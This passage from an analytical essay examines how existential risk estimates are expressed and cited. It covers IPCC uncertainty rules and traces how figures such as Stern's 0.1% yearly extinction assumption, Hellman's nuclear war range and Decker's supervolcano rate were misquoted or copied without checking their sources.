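Everyone in the debate could support this rule. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Hickman would ask which range they mean, but the answer would not change the decision. Baum would say the officials do not need a probability here.

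The agreement does not cover what else the government should do. The first reader also argued that policies should be helpful on balance if the risk is high. The reporting rule passes that test, but it might be far too little, and a government that adopts only policies like it is still betting that the risk is low.

### How official assessments handle the problem

The IPCC's rules are a compromise between publishing a number for everything and publishing none. Under Mastrandrea and colleagues' guidance, the form of a finding depends on how much the authors know:

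- If they understand a process poorly, they rate only the evidence and agreement, and explain what drives the outcome.
- If they know the direction of an effect or its order of magnitude, they add a confidence level where they can.
- If they can defend a range, they give its probability where possible, and report the chance of values outside it if appropriate.
- If they can support a probability for an event with high or very high confidence, they state it, along with their assumptions.

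Under these rules, astronomers could publish a probability that a large asteroid will hit the Earth this century, but nobody could yet publish a probability of extinction from AI as an agreed finding. That restriction is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor want. But the guidance also encourages authors to report unlikely outcomes with very large effects, with numbers when possible and in words when not, so evidence too poor to support a probability is no reason to leave out the danger.

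Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, as in the IDEA protocol. They want every finding to come with a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind it, something Ord's critics found missing from his table.

Official work on nuclear war, such as the National Academies and RAND reports mentioned earlier, often focuses on how a war could start. An official who disagrees with every probability in RAND's fault trees can still use the trees to see which failures would have to happen together.

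## Why weak estimates keep being cited

Beard and colleagues' most serious charge is that researchers on existential risk still cite weak estimates when better ones exist. A reader can check this for a particular figure by tracing it to its original source, and sometimes finds that it means something quite different from what she was told.

### Following a figure to its source

The reader should write down the number, the event, the period and the author's word for the number, such as "estimate" or "assumption". She then opens the work the author cites and looks for the same number. If the number there comes from an earlier work, she opens that too, and continues until she reaches a person who counted events, did a calculation, asked for opinions or assumed a value. At each step she compares what she finds with her notes, because the event or the period can change while the number stays the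 same.

Sometimes the cited source doesn't contain the number. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cited a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance of an accidental pandemic from American laboratories, but Rowe and Beard found no explicit mention of those probabilities in it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie may have worked them out from other numbers in the report, but a reader would need to see how. The only sources Rowe and Beard found for Pamlin and Armstrong's figures on nuclear war were two website addresses.

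A reference can also point to the wrong work. In the 2024 reprint of their review, Beard and colleagues compare Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of pandemic risk with Fouchier's, but the note for the first estimate cites a 2016 article by Inglesby and David Relman. That article reuses the 0.2% infection rate from the earlier work. A reader who checked only the article might mistake it for a second, independent source for the rate.

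Once she has found the origin, she should look for corrections and for later estimates of the same thing. She should also check whether other figures that seem to agree with hers have the same origin.

### The Stern Review's 0.1%

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern completed a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern thought the welfare of people not yet born should count as much as ours, reduced only by the chance that they will never exist, so he needed a yearly probability of human extinction. He used 0.1%. At that rate, a benefit 100 years from now counts for about 90% as much as the same benefit today, compared with 37% at a rate of 1% a year.

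Most of Stern's readers would have preferred a higher rate, so, according to Rowe and Beard, he chose 0.1%, the highest he thought might be justified. That figure covered extinction from any cause, not just climate change. Rowe and Beard also suspect that Martin Rees's warnings strongly influenced Stern. If so, his figure and Rees's are not independent.

The Stern Review's figure of a 0.1% risk of extinction each year compounds to 9.5% over a century. Ten years after the review, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) used the yearly figure in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation. According to the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, they wrote in the main text that the review had "suggested" the figure, but called it an "estimate" in a full-page quotation meant to catch the eye.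 They added that, if the figure was correct, a typical person was over five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a road accident.

Robinson Meyer based an article in The Atlantic on that comparison on 29 April 2016. A critic on Tumblr then pointed out that Stern had only assumed the 0.1%. The report's authors published a correction that linked to the critic's post, and got The Atlantic to change its article. The magazine's correction note gave the yearly chance as .01, which is ten times too high.

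Other writers had their own versions:

- In Fortune, Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, presented the 0.1% as something the Stern Review's authors believed. He also turned a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a car crash into 1.2%, when it is about 0.8%.
- Naharnet's *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely* has what appears to be Meyer's uncorrected text, in which the 0.1% is an estimate.
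- On the technology site Slashdot, HughPickens.com, in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, credited the figure to the Global Challenges Foundation and described it as the risk from climate change or an accidental nuclear war. Meyer had mentioned those two dangers just before he introduced Stern's figure, so the summary seems to have run two sentences together.
- BioEdge, a bioethics news site, attributed the report's conclusions to Oxford experts' calculations.
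- The Irish Times' *Apocalypse soon* gives a yearly risk of 0.1% to 0.2% without mentioning Stern, then a risk of 9.5% over a century. That matches only the lower yearly figure, since 0.2% a year comes to 18%.

These versions presented an economist's assumption as a scientific finding, and one of them added a cause. Sandman thinks the report's authors did as much as anyone could reasonably expect to put things right. He also thinks their main argument still holds, since people take precautions against car crashes despite the low odds and could do the same for extinction. That seems fair, but Meyer's article depended on the comparison with car crashes, which had no evidence to support it.

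Other assumptions have also been reported as predictions. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a computer model that assumed a fairly mild influenza pandemic. The model gave 2 to 7.4 million deaths, and journalists widely reported this as the agency's prediction for bird flu.

### The Oxford survey and the unknown risks

Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report estimates that, over 100 years, unknown risks have a 5% chance of doing enough harm to possibly set off a collapse, and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse. Rowe and Beard found that Pamlin and Armstrong cite only one source for these estimates, the informal survey of people at the 2008 Oxford conference.

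The survey does not supply the 0.1%. Its participants gave a median of 19% for extinction from all causes by 2100, and their medians for the named threats add up to about 17%. The difference of about 2% is 20 times Pamlin and Armstrong's figure, and subtracting medians is unreliable anyway. Pamlin and Armstrong probably chose both numbers using their own judgement. That is a legitimate way to estimate a category nobody can study, but the citation makes the numbers look like survey results.

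The same survey is also one of their two sources for artificial intelligence, one of five for nanotechnology and one of six for synthetic biology. The other source for artificial intelligence is a blog post and its comments. In all four lists of sources, as Rowe and Beard reproduce them, the survey's title has the stray words "civil wars" attached. Somebody probably copied one faulty reference from list to list. Mistakes like this help anyone trace a figure, because two authors who make the same odd error probably used the same source.

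Millett and Snyder-Beattie also used the survey, for the risk from pandemics. If their figures agree with Pamlin and Armstrong's on some point, that may be because both sets of figures came from the same survey.

Ord later estimated a one in 30 chance that unforeseen risks from human activity would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, about 33 times Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for all unknown risks. Neither estimate has enough evidence behind it to cast doubt on the other.

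### Hellman's 10%

In 2008, Martin Hellman estimated the risk of a nuclear war growing out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 2% to 39% over a century. In 2011, he put the risk of nuclear war in the next century at 10%.

The 10% is within Hellman's earlier range, but the range does not imply that particular figure. He may have taken the geometric mean of the two yearly rates, which is 0.1%, or 9.5% a century. The ordinary midpoint would have given him 23%. Rowe and Beard say that he drew on his lower bound, but the low end of the range is 2% a century. Their description makes sense only if they mean that the whole range was a lower bound, because Hellman had left out every route to war except a crisis of that type.

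A reader who sees only the 10% cannot tell that the original range spanned a factor of 25 or that it rested on a single crisis. Hellman also noted that prominent people had endorsed his 2008 analysis, which he said had led to a statement calling for thorough studies of the risks of deterrence. Their support shows they thought the question deserved proper research, but it is not evidence that the risk is 10%.

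The middle of Hellman's range is the same as Stern's assumption, 0.1% a year, but only by coincidence. Stern chose a high figure for human extinction from any cause, and Hellman chose cautious inputs for one kind of nuclear war. Someone who found both figures might think that two researchers had independently reached the same result.

### Decker's eruption rate

Robert Decker's 1990 rate for supervolcanoes is usually quoted as one eruption every 50,000 years. Beard and colleagues say that existential risk researchers cite it widely, but do not name any of them.

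The same rate appears without Decker's name. In a 2016 article, Phil Torres wrote that an eruption capable of causing a volcanic winter happens about once every 50,000 years, citing only the geological record. Tonn and Stiefel gave the same rate and cited Bethan Harris's 2008 article. Rowe and Beard found Harris's figures in a 2004 paper by Ben Mason and colleagues, which she had not explicitly credited as their source.

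Much of the uncertainty about the rate had been lost by the time Tonn and Stiefel's paper used it. Harris also gave a 75% chance of an eruption of the largest class within a million years, which implies one about every 720,000 years. That is about one-fourteenth of the rate Tonn and Stiefel took from the same article.

Decker may have underestimated how often these eruptions happen. The 2018 estimate mentioned earlier puts the interval at 17,000 years for eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres, making them about three times as frequent as he thought. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2018 study that gives an interval of 60,000 to 6 million years for eruptions as large as the one at Toba 74,000 years ago. A writer who quotes a rate therefore has to say how large an eruption she means. Repeating Decker's figure alone is hard to defend, since a writer could easily give the later estimates with it.

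### Pisani's missing paper

The Great Filter argument starts from the fact that nobody has found signs of alien civilisations. Something seems to stop lifeless planets from producing civilisations that we could see. If the main obstacle usually comes after a civilisation reaches our level of technology, humanity's prospects are poor.

Several authors cite a 2006 working paper by Robert Pisani, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, for an estimate of existential risk based on this argument. Beard and colleagues report that Pisani never published the paper and that no version of it was available online. Readers can't check his assumptions, or even whether his figure was for extinction. They also can't tell from the citations alone which of these authors had read the paper.

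A reader in this position can write to Pisani or to the people who cited him. If none of them can supply a copy, she should leave the figure out. Beard and colleagues know of one other attempt to measure existential risk from the absence of visible civilisations, by James Miller and D. Felton in 2017. It produces no final number because the result depends on how many civilisations in our neighbourhood have reached our level of development, which Miller and Felton did not estimate. She could still cite their paper for its reasoning.

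Beard and colleagues' own collection has entries that readers cannot fully check. One is a forecast of nuclear war from the Good Judgment Project. The project's data are not public, and Beard and colleagues knew of the forecast from a post by Carl Shulman. Another is David Manheim's unpublished study of infectious disease experts. Both entries are clearly labeled, so readers at least know not to rely on them too much.

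### How common the problem is

These cases show that people sometimes cite weak figures. Beard and colleagues claim that people do so often, but they support this with phrases such as "widely cited" and "several sources cite" rather than a list or a count, so a reader cannot tell whether a tenth of the field does this or most of it.

A count of citations would not show how often papers rely on weak estimates, because some cite a figure to criticise it. Suppose 300 papers give a figure for one of these hazards and 90 of them use a weak one. If 30 of the 90 criticise it and another 20 appeared before anything better existed, the other 40 relied on a weak figure when a better one was available. They make up 16% of the 250 papers that remain once those 50 are excluded. Two readers would have to grade the papers separately, after agreeing in advance on which estimates were better. ÓhÉigeartaigh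 mentions a 2024 bibliometric analysis of research on global catastrophic risk, by Florian Jehn and colleagues, which might supply the papers for such a study.

In a later series of blog posts, *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that prominent estimates for climate change, artificial intelligence and biological threats go well beyond their evidence. Examining estimates one at a time is a good way to find out what is wrong with each, but the series cannot show how common exaggeration is, because he chose cases where he thought the risk was exaggerated. Weak estimates can also understate the risk, as Hellman's did when he left out crises to avoid seeming alarmist.

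*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) points out that journalists repeatedly describe Ord's one-in-six estimate as the risk of extinction, although it also covers outcomes that people would survive. The paper also says that his estimate for artificial intelligence relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, and questions whether such a survey can show that AI is an existential risk. Ord can't simply have copied the survey's result, because its median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% and his figure was 10%. But however much he relied on it, readers should not count the two as separate evidence.

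Recent practice is mixed. In 2025 ÓhÉigeartaigh used the 2018 study of volcanoes instead of Decker's rate. He quoted Ord's one in 30 for engineered pandemics, but set it beside Millett and Snyder-Beattie's view that they are extremely unlikely to cause extinction, and warned that robust probabilities are not possible. He was less careful with Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' work on natural extinction, reporting that the risk is below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, our genus would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving as long as it has, so the true rate could be higher. He did add Seth Baum's warning that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not.

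### Possible explanations

The five cases most directly support the ordinary explanation that people copy figures from one another without going back to the source. Meyer, for example, does not seem to have checked what Stern wrote, and several authors cite a paper that readers cannot obtain. We do not know how often this happens.

Beard and colleagues give a different reason for poor practice. They think researchers leave out their uncertainty because admitting it would make them seem less credible, and leave out their reasoning because others might find mistakes in it. They cite no evidence for this. The closest example in their review is the disease experts who refused to let Manheim quote them, but those experts were afraid of being associated with an extreme subject, not of giving a wide range.

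An experiment could test whether readers trust an author less for giving a range. It would tell some readers that a risk is 2% and others that it is between 0.1% and 10%, then ask both groups how much they trust the author. If the range lowered trust, that would explain why authors publish single numbers, but it would not fully explain why other people prefer those numbers to better ones.

There is somewhat more evidence that ease of use matters. In their comparison of methods, Beard and colleagues list six kinds of hazard for which researchers had used extrapolation or toy models, and none for which they had used Bayesian networks. If easy methods produce more of the published figures, people will cite those figures more often even if they choose at random. It is also plausible, though untested, that simple results are cited more because they are easier to repeat. A journalist can put 0.1%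 in a headline, but would need a paragraph to explain Barrett and colleagues' range of 0.001% to 7%.

Beard and colleagues also have the impression, not based on a study, that people agree more readily with one well-known person than with a group's combined judgement. Stern's case fits this at first, since Meyer described the review as the British government's premier report on its subject. But some later writers repeated the number without mentioning Stern. Pisani's paper was also cited, although he was hardly famous.

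No outcome that people live to see can refute an estimate of extinction risk, whether the estimate is weak or careful. This explains why weak figures survive, but not why people choose them over strong ones. People can also still check some parts of an estimate. Geologists can test Decker's rate against new evidence, and anyone can check whether Hellman's 10% follows from his inputs.

Cremer and Kemp offer an explanation based on the field itself, which they describe as relatively small, with most of its researchers in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. They say the dominant view is a "techno-utopian approach", whose supporters think that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value and that we have an overwhelming duty to protect it. They report that Bostrom's two main papers defining existential risk have 1,046 citations between them, far more than alternative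 frameworks have. They also argue that researchers prioritize speculative dangers such as AI partly because it is easier to tell a complete story about how these could kill everyone.

This is good evidence that a few people have shaped the field's definitions, but less direct evidence about its numbers. The Oxford survey provides some direct evidence about the numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom carried it out at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Armstrong and Snyder-Beattie, who worked at the same institute, both used it in later publications. Colleagues know one another's work and may be slower than strangers to question it.

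But a small field can also correct itself quickly. The 2016 report had accepted the criticism of its Stern figure by 10 May, less than two weeks after Meyer's article appeared. Most of the strange versions of the figure came from journalists and websites outside the field, who could repeat a striking number without sharing Bostrom's view of the future.

### When a rough figure is acceptable

A rough number can be useful as a placeholder. A team designing a food reserve might assume a 1% chance of a global famine so it can do the rest of the calculation, then test whether the design would change at 0.1% or 5%. Stern's 0.1% served much the same purpose, and he openly explained why he wanted it.

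Authors often give warnings that later writers leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom called their survey informal, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie offered their numbers as first guesses. Sandman notes that the 2016 report says elsewhere that nobody can robustly estimate the yearly risk of extinction. It would be unfair to blame the report for every later use of its figures, but it could have repeated the warning next to the quotation about car crashes, where it mattered most.

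Weak estimates are sometimes cited because nothing better exists. Rowe and Beard accept that when there is very little information, a survey like the Oxford one can be a first step towards deciding which risks matter most. Decker's rate was also reasonable to cite in 1995, long before the newer studies of large eruptions. But this defence weakens as research improves. Someone who cited the Oxford survey on the risk from artificial intelligence today would have to explain why they had ignored much larger surveys of AI researchers and the 2022 forecasting tournament.

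The defence also depends on how the new author uses the number. If she writes that Stern assumed a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction when he set his discount rate, she has reported it accurately. But multiplying it by the world's population to get eight million expected deaths a year treats it as a measurement.

### Collecting estimates in one place

Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates makes many of these checks easier. It collects figures from scattered books, papers and interviews, so readers can see how much the estimators disagree. Comparing the figures also helps expose mistakes, such as the confusion Aird noticed over which outcome Fergus Simpson's figure covers.

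A table of estimates can make figures look comparable when they are not. One row may hold an assumption made for a discount rate, and the next may hold the result of a detailed fault tree. Entries may also share a source, so a reader may mistake similar numbers for independent agreement. Participants in the 2022 tournament, for example, saw 5% repeated in their list of earlier AI estimates, but they could not know how much weight to give it without knowing how many of those entries were independent.

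Rowe and Beard reduce this danger in their appendix by listing each figure with its source and a short account of how the author reached it. They explain that Stern wanted a discount rate and show that Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. A database could have separate columns for the outcome, the author's purpose and any earlier estimate the figure depends on. Readers could then sort by the last column to see which numbers share a source.
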